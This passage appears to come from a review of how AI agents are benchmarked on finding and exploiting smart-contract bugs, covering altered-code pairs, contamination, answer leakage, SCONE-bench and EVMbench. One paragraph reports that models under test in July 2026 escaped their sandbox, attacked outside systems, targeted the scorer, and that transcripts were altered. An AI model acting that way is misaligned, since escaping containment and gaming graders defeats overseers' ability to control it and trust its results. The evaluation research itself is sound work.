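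Adding Slither's report raised balanced accuracy by 3 points with the short prompt and 4 with the long one. The models' findings also agreed with Slither's much more often, with agreement rising 354% in one configuration. Susan and colleagues conclude that models tend to repeat the tool's findings. If so, the repetition did little harm on these pairs, since the share of safe partners flagged rose by less than a point with the short prompt and fell with the long one.

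### Rearranged code

Programmers often reorganise code without changing what it does. Zhu and colleagues collected 21 common edits of this kind from real projects, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function, and had a model apply them to the vulnerable programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 63.3% to an average of 36.8%. Across six combinations of model and scaffold, the rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. But one edit raised Claude Opus 5's rate from 26.7% to 30.0%.

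In one case the researchers compared two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library. In the later version, a developer had moved some code into a separate function, which left two related calls in different files. The agent found the bug in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed false leads until its budget ran out. In a sample of failed runs on altered programs, however, the agent ran out of budget in only 20%. In the rest, it submitted an input that triggered no bug and stopped. Quadrupling the budget raised success on the altered code to about 42%, still well below the original rate.

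Zhu and colleagues chose programs whose original versions GPT-5.6 Sol could solve within 20 minutes, so the originals may have been unusually easy for that model, and almost any rewriting might have made them harder. This can't fully explain the result, because neither reformatting the code nor replacing one kind of branch with another made the programs harder.

Edits like these may change more than appearance. Moving related lines to different files gives a reader more to find and remember, and would probably slow a human down too. A lower score could mean that the agent never gathered the relevant code, or that it did but missed the flaw.

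An experiment on smart contracts separates these two failures fairly well. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called DeLLMGuard, so the researchers have an interest in showing that it confuses agents. They are not the group behind CyberChainBench. DeLLMGuard spreads a contract over several addresses without changing its rules. The source code remains public, but the address where users interact with the contract no longer leads straight to the code. The researchers applied DeLLMGuard to 387 contracts from SCONE-bench and gave each agent only the public address. Another model compared the agent's report with an account of the real flaw, which had been checked by two experts.

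Over all contracts and three models, the share of reports that fully identified the flaw fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. The next table shows how far the agents got on the 341 contracts that had a simple structure to begin with. The first column is for the original contracts and the others are for the altered ones, in percent of runs:

| Model | Found flaw, original | Followed first link | Reached main contract | Read decompiled code | Found flaw, altered |
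|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 59.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2 | 81.2 | 43.7 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4 | 94.1 | 86.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 often stopped before it reached the contract with the main code. In one run it mistook a constant for an address and reported no vulnerability after ten actions. Claude Opus 4.8 usually reached the main contract but rarely got readable code from it. GLM 5.2 read the code in most runs but still missed the flaw.

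None of the three agents retrieved the published source code. To find it, an agent had to identify the address that had created the main contract and look there. In 1,161 runs on all 387 contracts, agents found that address in only 43 and examined it in 15. They otherwise looked no further than the main contract and worked from its bytecode. As one might expect, GLM 5.2 did about as well here as in a separate condition where the source wasn't public, finding 12.9% of the flaws compared with 13.5%. The other two did somewhat worse here than in that condition.

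Huang, Ji and colleagues also told two of the models exactly how the defence worked. GPT-5.5 improved from 12 correct reports to 32, and GLM 5.2 fell from 44 to 35. On the original contracts, they had made 96 and 109 respectively. These agents fail by the definition above, because their verdicts changed when exploitability didn't. But they mostly failed at finding the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they can reason about a protocol's economics once they have it. Merely adding comments to the code had no consistent effect. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 found fewer flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8 found more.

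### Changes that remove the exploit

To test the other half of the definition, a tester has to change whether the attack works and leave nearly everything else alone.

Testers usually create the second version of a contract by patching the first. Swapping two lines is enough to fix the reentrancy bug described earlier. An agent that recognises only the general shape of a withdrawal function will report a bug in both versions or in neither. But if the tester adds a well-known protective line such as `nonReentrant`, the agent can recognise the repair as easily as the bug. The repaired contract may also contain another bug, which an agent would be right to report. Susan and colleagues therefore ignored findings unrelated to the pair's defect.

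For economic exploits, the tester can keep the code the same and change the state of the blockchain, such as how much money a pool holds or how much a lender can lend. The agent can't tell the two cases apart from the source alone, so it has to work out whether the attack would be profitable. The tester might overlook a way to make it profitable, as in the earlier example of the lender with only $30,000. A more cautious tester would make the pool deeper. A lender that advances 75% of the collateral's value can lose money only if its oracle reports a price more than a third too high, so the case is safe from this attack if nobody can borrow enough to move the price that far.

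The two cases should get different verdicts only if the tester asks the agent whether anyone can make a profit now. An auditor would report this lender's price oracle in both cases, because the pool might shrink next month.

Another way is to keep the suspicious code and put a guard somewhere else. Suppose the lender still reads the pool's current price, but a second contract blocks all loans if that price differs by more than 5% from the previous block's. An agent that applies the simple rule from Sun and colleagues will report a bug, while one that reads the second contract will see that a price jump within a single transaction would not help an attacker.

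However, the guard may be weaker than the tester thinks. An attacker with their own capital could raise the price by 5% in each of six blocks, leaving it 34% too high. On the real blockchain, other traders would probably push the price back down between blocks, but a mainnet fork has no other traders. The "safe" case could therefore be exploitable on the fork where the agent is tested.

Schefold built a look-alike of this kind by keeping a contract's structure and privileged function but replacing the step that took the money with harmless bookkeeping. The owner still had considerable powers that a model could fairly warn about, so Schefold counted an answer as wrong only if it claimed the contract contained a way to take the deposits.

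A test can make agents seem more discerning than they are if it lacks safe contracts that resemble the vulnerable ones. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on past price-manipulation attacks and on a random sample of established contracts that they treated as safe. Claude Code found 64% of the vulnerable contracts and Codex found 50%, and neither raised a false alarm for price manipulation. But if few of the safe contracts read a price from a pool, an agent that flagged every contract that did so would also have raised few false alarms.

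### Bugs that testers write

A tester can also take code with no known bug and add one. Nobody has published a report on the new bug, so the agent has to find it without having read about it. But if the original code is well known, the agent may remember it and notice the difference. Many of the easiest bugs to add, such as a deleted permission check, are also known types. The added bug may be in code that no attacker can reach, or the original code may already have had a bug that nobody had found.

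Sun and colleagues automate something close to this to improve their detector's rules. A model reads the current rule, works out what kind of bug it would miss, and writes a contract with that bug. It also writes safe contracts that the rule would wrongly report. Each label rests on the model's explanation of why the contract is vulnerable or safe, and nobody runs an exploit to confirm it. These labels may be good enough for finding weaknesses in a rule, and the researchers measure the final detector on real contracts. A test of reasoning that used such labels would be circular, because an agent could lose points for disagreeing with another model's mistake.

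Schefold did check the contracts by running them. Models detected the theft mechanism in 41.0% of responses for contracts not designed to deceive and 21.0% for deceptive ones. Claude Opus helped write the deceptive contracts, and Schefold revised them in response to the clues Claude Opus used to detect them, so they may be harder for that family of models than for others. With only 13 contracts in all, a few unusual ones could change the averages substantially. The models also had to answer immediately from bytecode, a much harder task than agents face in most benchmarks.

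Some exploits need two flaws. The Hegic contract discussed earlier had an outdated share record and a disabled check, and repairing either would probably have stopped the repeated withdrawals. To test whether an agent connects the two flaws, a tester could write four versions of the contract, with both flaws, only the first, only the second, or neither. An agent that reports each flaw wherever it appears will flag three versions, although only the one with both flaws is exploitable. The test fails if either flaw is exploitable alone, so the tester has to attack the single-flaw versions as seriously as the combined one.

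*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes an auditing tool that prompts a model to imagine attacks that chain isolated bugs, and to assume that an attacker has already tampered with the contract's surroundings. These prompts might help an auditor, but because they suggest chaining, the tool's results can't show whether the model would have tried it unprompted.

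### Checking the variants by running them

Each variant needs a label, and running the code is the best way to get one. An exploitable variant is simple to label because the tester can run a reference exploit on a mainnet fork and confirm that it makes a profit.

A tester who changes only the code's appearance has to show that its behaviour hasn't changed. Deleting a comment or renaming an internal variable doesn't alter the compiled instructions, so the tester can compare them directly. Renaming a public function takes a little more work, because callers use an identifier derived from its name, and the tester has to update that identifier in the reference exploit and any other contracts that call the function. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each altered program, ran its own tests and replayed the known exploit. If anything failed, they sent the errors back to the model that had made the edit.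 Huang, Ji and colleagues required the main contract's bytecode to be identical before and after, and rejected any altered version with unexpected changes in stored data.

Even a routine update can break a variant. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), a paper on automated exploits, had models rewrite old contracts for Solidity 0.8.26. Some reentrancy attacks then showed up as arithmetic errors or failed transactions. Suppose a withdrawal function sends money before subtracting the amount from the caller's balance. In older versions of Solidity, a second subtraction can take the balance below zero, which wraps it round to a huge number and lets the attacker keep the money. The newer version stops with an error that undoes the entire attack, although the contract still looks like a textbook case of reentrancy. The researchers checked the rewritten contracts by hand and excluded those that no longer matched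 the originals.

Safe variants are the hardest to confirm. The reference exploit must fail and the contract's ordinary functions must still work, but a different exploit might succeed. A tester can have strong agents attack the variant for a long time and, for economic exploits, use an optimiser to search over the amounts, but neither proves that the variant is safe. Proving it requires showing a limit on what any attacker could gain, as in the argument that an attacker can profit only if the oracle's price is more than a third too high.

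### Scoring a whole family

Suppose a tester makes four variants of one contract: the exploitable original, the original with neutral names, a patched version with the original names, and a patched version with neutral names. Only the first two are exploitable. The tester can count the correct verdicts or give credit only when all four are correct.

| System | Verdicts right | Families completed |
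|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 2 of 4 | None |
| Flags nothing | 2 of 4 | None |
| Flags whatever has the original names | 2 of 4 | None |
| Guesses at random | 2 of 4 on average | 1 in 16 |
| Gets each verdict right 90% of the time, independently | 3.6 of 4 on average | 66% |

The third system gets the named exploitable contract and the unnamed patched one right, but not for a valid reason. The random guesser completes a family with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Guessing "exploitable" more or less often doesn't help. If the guesser flags a contract with probability p, it completes a family with probability p²(1 − p)², which is highest when p is one half. With p at one half, it would complete about six of 100 families, and rarely more than twelve.

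Averages over single items can also hide instability. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for hardware design, found that renaming raised one model's average accuracy by 9.8 points, but the model then failed 19.5% of the items it had previously answered correctly.

Susan and colleagues scored each contract separately, so their counts give only a range for the number of complete pairs, in which the model judges both contracts correctly. With altered names and the short prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode reported 38 of the 88 defective contracts and 24 of the safe partners. It completed only 14 pairs if all 24 false alarms were on pairs where it also reported the defective contract, and 38 if none were. Averaged over all the configurations, the share of complete pairs is between 8% and 31%, while random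 guessing would complete 25%. The lower limit is essentially recall minus the share of safe contracts flagged, a measure called Youden's J, which Iuliano and colleagues use to summarise how well a model distinguishes defective contracts from safe ones.

Testers should report two simpler figures alongside family scores: how often the verdict changed when exploitability changed, and how often it stayed the same when only the names changed. A system that flags everything scores zero on the first and 100% on the second. Testers should run each variant several times, because agents often give different answers to the same question, so a changed verdict may not be caused by the edit. Huang, Ji and colleagues ran each case once, which is enough for an average over hundreds of contracts but not for judging a single family.

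In an exploit test, even an agent that does nothing will fail to exploit a safe contract, so agents should get credit for a safe contract only if they state that no attack would be profitable. If an agent makes a profit from a variant labelled safe, the label is wrong, and the tester should correct it before scoring any agent on that family of variants.

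## Memorised bugs and leaked answers

Most benchmarks use real contracts whose bugs are already public, so an agent may be able to name a bug without finding it in the code. In the attack on Euler, for example, the faulty function let users donate tokens without checking their debts. One agent might name this function because its training data described the attack. This is training contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. A second agent might look up the attack during the test. This is answer leakage, access to a test's answers while taking the test. A third might use neither source and instead apply the general rule that a lender should check a borrower's debts whenever collateral leaves their account. All three would earn the same point, but only the third agent's method would also work on a new protocol.

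General knowledge of bug types is legitimate. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count prior access as contamination only if it lets a system earn its score through something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination therefore depends on what the tester claims to show. An agent that has read a hundred reports on reentrancy is fairly prepared for a test of whether it can find reentrancy. Familiarity with similar attacks is a much bigger problem if the tester claims that the agent can work out new ways to abuse a protocol's economics.

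### A public record of the answers

The public record of smart-contract security failures is unusually complete. It includes contest findings, the exploit code in DeFiHackLabs, post-mortems by security firms, and the attacks themselves, which stay on the blockchain. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, thinks most language models have probably trained on DeFiHackLabs, but outsiders can rarely check. Angulo and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a text was absent from a closed model's training data by questioning the model, so testers often have to record whether the model saw it as "unknown".

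Models tested on EVMbench may have already seen its answers in training. According to Peng and colleagues, about 36 of its 40 code repositories come from audit contests that ended before August 2025, while many of the models tested on it came out in late 2025 or 2026. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, raises the same objection. EVMbench blocks web access so that an agent can't look up an audit report during the test, but this doesn't remove what the model has already learned. OpenZeppelin concedes that remembering a report may not lead the agent straight to the bug, but it still makes the test less informative.

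OpenAI released EVMbench on 18 February 2026. Five days later, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), it abandoned a popular coding benchmark, partly because models had trained on its answers.

### Leaks during the test

Even without web access, an agent may find the answer in a code repository's version history, which can include the later commit that fixed the bug. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether known flaws in third-party software are exploitable in a project that uses it, removes this history and keeps the answers outside the agent's container. It still lets agents search the web, because security experts wrote the answers for the benchmark and never published them.

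Tests on a mainnet fork can also leak the answer, because the fork gets its data from a node that may hold the blockchain's whole history, including the attack the agent is supposed to work out. In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues withhold the tool for tracing transactions in the detect and exploit tasks. They also block all outside connections except those to model providers, block explorers (services for searching a blockchain's records) and archive nodes. But explorers and archive nodes both hold records of the attack, so an agent that could query them freely might find it there. In one test of price-manipulation attacks, an agent's successes fell from 10 to 2 out of 20 after the testers closed a leak.

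A capable agent may also break out of its sandbox. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark did so and attacked outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had targeted the scorer. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so we can't tell from this incident how often such escapes would happen.

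Angulo and colleagues conclude from cases like these that whoever runs a benchmark has to read the transcripts to check for leaked answers. Training contamination depends on the model and the test material, but leakage depends on what happens in a particular run, so the benchmark's designers can't rule it out in advance. Even the transcripts may be unreliable after an escape. In the July incident, investigators found that they had been altered.

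### How SCONE-bench splits its cases by date

The usual way to control for memorisation is to test a model on attacks that happened after its training data ended. The best-known example is SCONE-bench, which Xiao and colleagues published in December 2025. Its 405 contracts come from DeFiHackLabs and ran on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain or Base blockchains. Three language models classified each attack as in or out of scope, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. Thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people were out of scope.

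The agent receives the contract's source code and information such as its token balances. It works on a mainnet fork with tools for compiling code, sending transactions and finding good trading routes. It has 60 minutes and starts with 1,000,000 native tokens (ether on Ethereum or BNB on Binance Smart Chain), so it seldom needs a flash loan. An exploit succeeds if it leaves the agent with a profit of at least 0.1 native tokens. Each model gets eight runs per contract, and only the best one counts. Xiao and colleagues also add up the simulated money stolen, which is a different measure from the share of contracts exploited.

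The ten models tested ranged from Llama 3 and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), counting a contract as exploited if at least one of up to 80 runs succeeded. Of the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after 1 March 2025, Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%).

If memorisation helped much, one would expect the agents to do better on the older cases. They did slightly worse, succeeding on 188 of the other 371, or 51%. A simple model shows how to read such a comparison. Suppose an agent can solve a share r of all cases unaided and also remembers the answers to a share m of the older ones. Its success rates are then:

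Later cases: r

Older cases: r + m(1 − r)

With r = 0.56 and 0.51 on the older cases, m is about −0.12. An agent can't remember a negative share of the answers, so something else must affect the result. It may be chance, since there are only 34 later cases, or the older cases may have been harder for other reasons. Either could hide a benefit from memorisation. The split measures memorisation only if the older and later cases are equally hard.

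CyberChainBench draws on the same collection of attacks, but its results suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the bugs in 455 cases from before 2025 but only 20.9% in 86 later ones. Remembering the answers to about 19% of the older cases would explain this gap, assuming Claude detected bugs in the other older cases at the later 20.9% rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

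Huang and colleagues say that the later cases postdate every model's knowledge cutoff. But according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, so that data could include reports of the 2025 attacks. The gap may still come from memorisation, because people have had longer to write about older attacks. The later bugs may also have been harder to find.

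Opus 4.7's exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that memory helps more with naming a bug than with writing new code to exploit it. In the exploit task, every agent also receives the vulnerable function and the type of bug, the facts a model is most likely to have remembered. If the 200 exploit cases have the same mix of dates as the full set, only about 32 are recent, so a six-point gap could easily be chance.

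Small samples have the same effect in *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark for ordinary software, which compared 15 cases from before each model's cutoff with 15 from after it. On patching, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the later cases and Claude Haiku scored 6.7 points lower, a difference of one case for each model.

### Moving the cutoff

Xiao and colleagues originally used 1 March 2025 as the cutoff for all ten models. With that cutoff, Opus 4.5 exploited 17 of 34 contracts, the figure given in early news reports such as The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says*. They have since moved Opus 4.5's cutoff to 1 June, and it exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that remain. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues ran an updated version of the test for Anthropic, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, with a cutoff of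 1 January 2026 and only 12 cases, all new.

| Cutoff | Cases after it | Model | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | 34 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (50%) |
| 1 June 2025 | 20 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 (65%) |
| 1 January 2026 | 12 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 (100%) |

The stricter cutoff raised Opus 4.5's success rate. If both figures come from the same runs, it exploited only 4 of the 14 contracts attacked between March and May, the ones it was more likely to have read about. So there's no sign that memorisation inflated the original score, but 20 cases are too few to rule that out, because 13 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

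June may still be too early. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5's training data ends in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5's in July 2025, but Xiao and colleagues still use March for Sonnet 4.5. The discrepancy may arise because "cutoff" has two meanings. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", when the data ends. For Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025. For a newer model in Anthropic's *Models overview*, they are August 2025 and January 2026.

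Contamination depends on the later date, because a model with patchy knowledge of a month may still have read about an attack that month. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own dates don't rule out prior exposure to the 34 attacks, although the news site CyberInsider wrote that the March cutoff ensured the models had none. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that some risk of contamination remained.

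### Could agents have carried out half of 2025's exploits?

Based on a result of 19 out of 34, Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out "more than half of the blockchain exploits carried out in 2025" without human help.

The 19 combines the successes of three models with up to eight runs each, so a contract counts if any of up to 24 attempts worked. With the original cutoff, the best single model exploited exactly half. The 34 are attacks from after 1 March, on three blockchains, that volunteers had reproduced and that involved no stolen keys or deception, so they are neither a full list nor a random sample of the year's exploits. The study also came out at the start of December, too early to cover most of that month. The share looks much smaller when measured in money, because the 19 simulated exploits were worth at most $4.6 million, while the Balancer attack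 in November alone took more than 25 times as much.

The agents also had advantages that a real attacker doesn't. They worked on contracts already known to have a profitable flaw, and they started with a million ether, which is worth billions of dollars. When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scanned 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws, they found only two they could exploit.

In other ways the test may understate what agents can do. Four Pillars argues that real attackers would guide an agent through several rounds of feedback, which the test didn't allow. Newer models are also stronger, as Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12 suggests. The 2025 result supports the conclusion that, given a contract known to be exploitable, at least one of three models could write a profitable attack for about half the cases in this collection. That conclusion assumes the models didn't remember any of the answers they needed.

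### Ways to keep a test clean

A more cautious tester can use release dates instead of training cutoffs. A model can't have trained on an attack that happened after its release, unless the developer later updates the model under the same name. Peng and colleagues took this approach and collected 22 incidents from after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had released, or were about to release, every model they tested. This avoids relying on developers' stated cutoffs, but it excludes every attack between the end of training and the release, and testers have to wait for new ones.

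A test is clean only if the answer became public after the model's training cutoff. The date of the attack doesn't establish this, because an auditor may have described the flaw a year earlier, or another protocol may already have lost money to the same code.

Testers try to keep answers out of future training data by putting a canary string, a unique piece of text, in a benchmark's files so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out. This only works if developers do the filtering. EVMbench has a canary string in its scripts and hints. As OpenZeppelin points out, this does nothing about audit reports that models have already trained on. The original reports don't contain the string either, so a future developer could remove every EVMbench file and still train on the answers.

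Testers can avoid the public record by writing private cases, but this takes a lot of expert time. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs, or more than 260 hours per program. These programs average 16,900 lines. A smart contract is usually much shorter, but a realistic protocol also needs pools, prices and users. Outsiders can't check the answers to a private test, and if a company runs its own model for the testers, it receives the questions.

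Keeping the questions private doesn't help if they are based on public material. If a tester writes a new question about the Euler attack and never publishes it, a model that has read a post-mortem can still answer from memory. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination and consider it common in cybersecurity, where the correct answer is usually public before anyone writes a test about it. VEX-Bench reduces the problem by asking experts for judgements that nobody had published, although agents may still know about the underlying flaws.

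Cheng and colleagues' update of SCONE-bench refreshes the cases as new attacks happen. This keeps the test current without anyone having to write new protocols, but each new model can make the latest cases unusable if its training data includes them. Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, so it may include any of the 12 attacks that happened that month. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, because the newer attacks may be easier or harder. Twelve cases is also a very small sample, so an agent that can exploit 78% of such contracts would still get all 12 right about one time in twenty. Cheng and colleagues also released the dataset, which lets others check it but makes later models more likely to be trained on it.

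### Old bugs in new contracts

Suppose a new lender launches next month, uses a small exchange pool as its price oracle, and loses its money a week later. Current models can't have read about the attack, but they have read about bZx, Harvest Finance and many other victims of the same flaw, and they know the standard way to exploit it. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination, where a new test item follows a known pattern. Whether it counts as contamination depends, as before, on what the test is meant to measure. It isn't a problem for a developer who wants to catch old mistakes in new code.

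Some of the incidents that Peng and colleagues collected were probably of this kind. All or nearly all agents detected six of the 22, and Peng and colleagues associate these six with well-known types of bug such as missing permission checks, reentrancy and arithmetic overflow. Four Pillars suspects that the later SCONE-bench attacks also repeat earlier ones, but it credits the agents with understanding the contracts' business logic rather than matching patterns. The date split can't show that the agents understood the logic, because an agent that recognised an old flaw would have got the same score.

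A tester can learn more by altering the later cases, as in the matched pairs described earlier. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results for both the original and altered versions. If the score drops on the altered versions by more than chance would explain, that suggests but doesn't prove that the agent relied on a familiar pattern. The tester could also check whether an earlier attack used the same flaw, and report scores for repeated and new flaws separately. With only 12 cases, however, both groups would be too small to learn much from.

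## Finding a bug compared with exploiting it

Two studies from early 2026 suggest opposite answers to whether AI agents find exploiting bugs harder than detecting them. In the first results from EVMbench, the benchmark that OpenAI and Paradigm released with the audit firm OtterSec in February, the best agent exploited 72% of the bugs in the exploit task, while the best detection score was 46%. A month later, Peng, Wu and Zhou reported that agents could find many of the flaws behind recent real attacks but could exploit none of them. One might expect the second result, because an agent that recognises a suspicious line can report a bug without knowing how to attack it.

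How often agents can exploit the bugs they find affects how to interpret both detection and exploit scores. If they can exploit nearly all of them, a working exploit adds little evidence beyond a correct report. If they often can't, a correct report may come from recognition alone.

### EVMbench's tasks and first results

At its release, EVMbench contained 120 serious bugs from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena contests, and several came from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments in dollar-linked tokens. Some tasks use contracts that their developers had not released, according to *EVMbench*, a post for Paradigm by Yukseloglu (2026).

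On the detect task, GPT-5 judges which of the auditors' findings appear in the agent's report. A second detection score weights each bug by the prize the auditors earned for it. *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a summary by Cantina, which sells security services, says that ten bugs account for about 73% of the prize money. A single bug can therefore change the second score a lot.

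On the exploit task, the agent sends transactions to a local blockchain through a filter that blocks the simulator's special commands, so it can't edit the balances directly. The grader replays the transactions, checks how much money moved, and gives partial credit for taking part of it. On the patch task, the grader runs the contract's original tests and the attack against the patched contract. The makers of the tasks also wrote a solution to each one to check that an agent could solve it.

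Not every bug suits every task, so the three scores cover different numbers of bugs:

| Task | Bugs | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Exploit | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |
| Patch | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |

GPT-5, which was about six months older, scored 31.9% on the exploit task, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. Yukseloglu says the top models exploited less than 20% when the project began.

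OpenAI's announcement now counts 117 bugs instead of 120 and gives exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. It doesn't explain the change, but removing one exploit bug would account for the new scores. The old scores correspond to 17⅓ and 7⅔ points out of 24, and the new ones to 16⅓ and 7⅔ out of 23. In that case, GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited the removed bug and GPT-5 had not. OpenZeppelin argued in March that at least four of the Tempo bugs don't work, which may explain some of the removals, though it would be an odd reason to remove a bug that an agent had apparently exploited. A change of one or two percentage points doesn't affect the dispute.

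### The hint experiments

The EVMbench team concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". The main evidence was an experiment in which giving an agent hints about the bugs raised the share it exploited from 63% to 96% and the share it patched from 39% to 94%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

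Peng and colleagues give more detail. The agent used GPT-5.2, and the hints came in levels. One level named the broken mechanism, and a further level added information related to the grading. On the exploit task, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% with the mechanism hint and 95.8% with both. On the patch task, the mechanism hint alone raised its score to 90.2%. (Cantina gives 73.8% and 93.9% for the mechanism hint and attributes them to GPT-5.3. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the exploit task without any help, so the starting score of 62.5% must belong to a weaker model.)

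A little algebra separates the two steps. Suppose an agent finds a share F of the bugs and can exploit a share C of those it finds:

Exploit score = F × C

If naming the mechanism helps an agent as much as finding the bug would, the score with that hint estimates C, the share of found bugs that the agent can exploit. For GPT-5.2, C is then about 76%. F, the share of bugs it finds, is its score without the hint divided by its score with it (62.5/76.4), or about 82%. The same calculation for patching gives a repair rate of about 90% and a finding rate of only 43%.

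On the patch task, finding the bug was clearly the hard part. The exploit result supports the team's conclusion less. GPT-5.2 seems to have lost about as much in building attacks as in finding bugs, and the grading hints raised its score by 19 points, compared with 14 for the mechanism hint. If the grading hints explained what the grader would check, some of the failures came from misunderstanding the goal. These estimates are rough because there are only 24 bugs, and the ones that are easy to find may also be easy to exploit.

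Comparing 72.2% on the exploit task with 45.6% on the detect task is also misleading. An agent without hints has to find a bug before it can exploit it, so GPT-5.3-Codex must have found at least 72% or so of the 24 exploit bugs. Finding a given bug can't be harder than finding and exploiting it, so either the 24 bugs are easier to spot than the other 96, or agents search harder when they have to steal something. OpenAI gives some support to the second explanation. On the exploit task, the agent can see that the money is still there and keep trying, while on the detect task, agents sometimes stop after finding one bug.

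### Twenty-six configurations

Peng, Wu and Zhou repeated the detect and exploit tasks between 28 February and 8 March 2026, while Peng was an intern at BlockSec. They left out patching because the hint results suggested that patching mostly measures detection. They tested 26 configurations for detection and 15 for exploitation. Each configuration combined a model, a scaffold and settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text a model may generate before it answers. The detection configurations used nine models from four families: Claude, GPT, Gemini and GLM.

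Claude Opus 4.6 again came first in detection, with 57 of 120 bugs (47.5%). The second-best configuration found 45, and most GPT configurations found 26 to 35. Gemini 3 Pro came last with 20, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 42. EVMbench had tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so its results made the Gemini family look much weaker than it had become.

To measure the effect of scaffolds, Peng and colleagues ran three models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in OpenCode. The number of bugs found, out of 120, was as follows:

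| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 27 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high effort | 30 | 28 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. That could move a configuration several places in the ranking, but the evidence is weak. Most configurations ran only once, and four of the six comparisons use the same model. Even if the two scaffolds were equally good, OpenCode would win five or more comparisons about one time in nine. The differences between models are also much larger.

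Using a scaffold built for auditing may matter more than choosing between general ones. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* reports that the company's own auditing tool found 67% of the bugs, compared with 47% for Opus 4.6. The company has an interest in the result.

Peng and colleagues emphasise that the rankings are unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth in detection but tenth in exploitation, while Gemini 3 Pro came last in detection and joint fourth in exploitation. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.2 slightly better at finding bugs, but its best exploit score came at the lowest reasoning setting (37.5%) and its worst at medium (16.7%). Some of this variation is probably noise, because the exploit results come from one run each on 24 bugs.

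Noise is less likely to explain a larger discrepancy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7% on the exploit task, depending on the effort setting, although EVMbench reported 72.2% for the same model in the same scaffold. GPT-5.2's best score was 25 points below the 62.5% from the hint experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. Both OpenAI models lost more than 20 points, which suggests that something in the setup changed, though Peng and colleagues present the new leader as a sign that rankings are unstable. One possible cause is the use of OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such services sometimes provide models that perform differently from the originals. Time limits could also have contributed.

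### Which bugs the agents found

In EVMbench's easiest cases, agents only had to notice something missing. All 26 configurations scored on the Canto project, and they averaged 88% on two others, THORWallet and Loop. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to well-known patterns such as missing permission checks and simple reentrancy.

A bug in Coinbase's smart wallet, a contract that holds its owners' assets, was much harder. The wallet can have several owners, each with a numbered place in a list. A signed request to remove an owner by number would also work on other blockchains, where that number might belong to someone else, so anyone who copied the request there could remove the wrong owner. Every line works as intended on a single blockchain. Only Opus 4.6 found the bug, and it recommended removing owners by identity instead of by number, which is how the developers fixed it.

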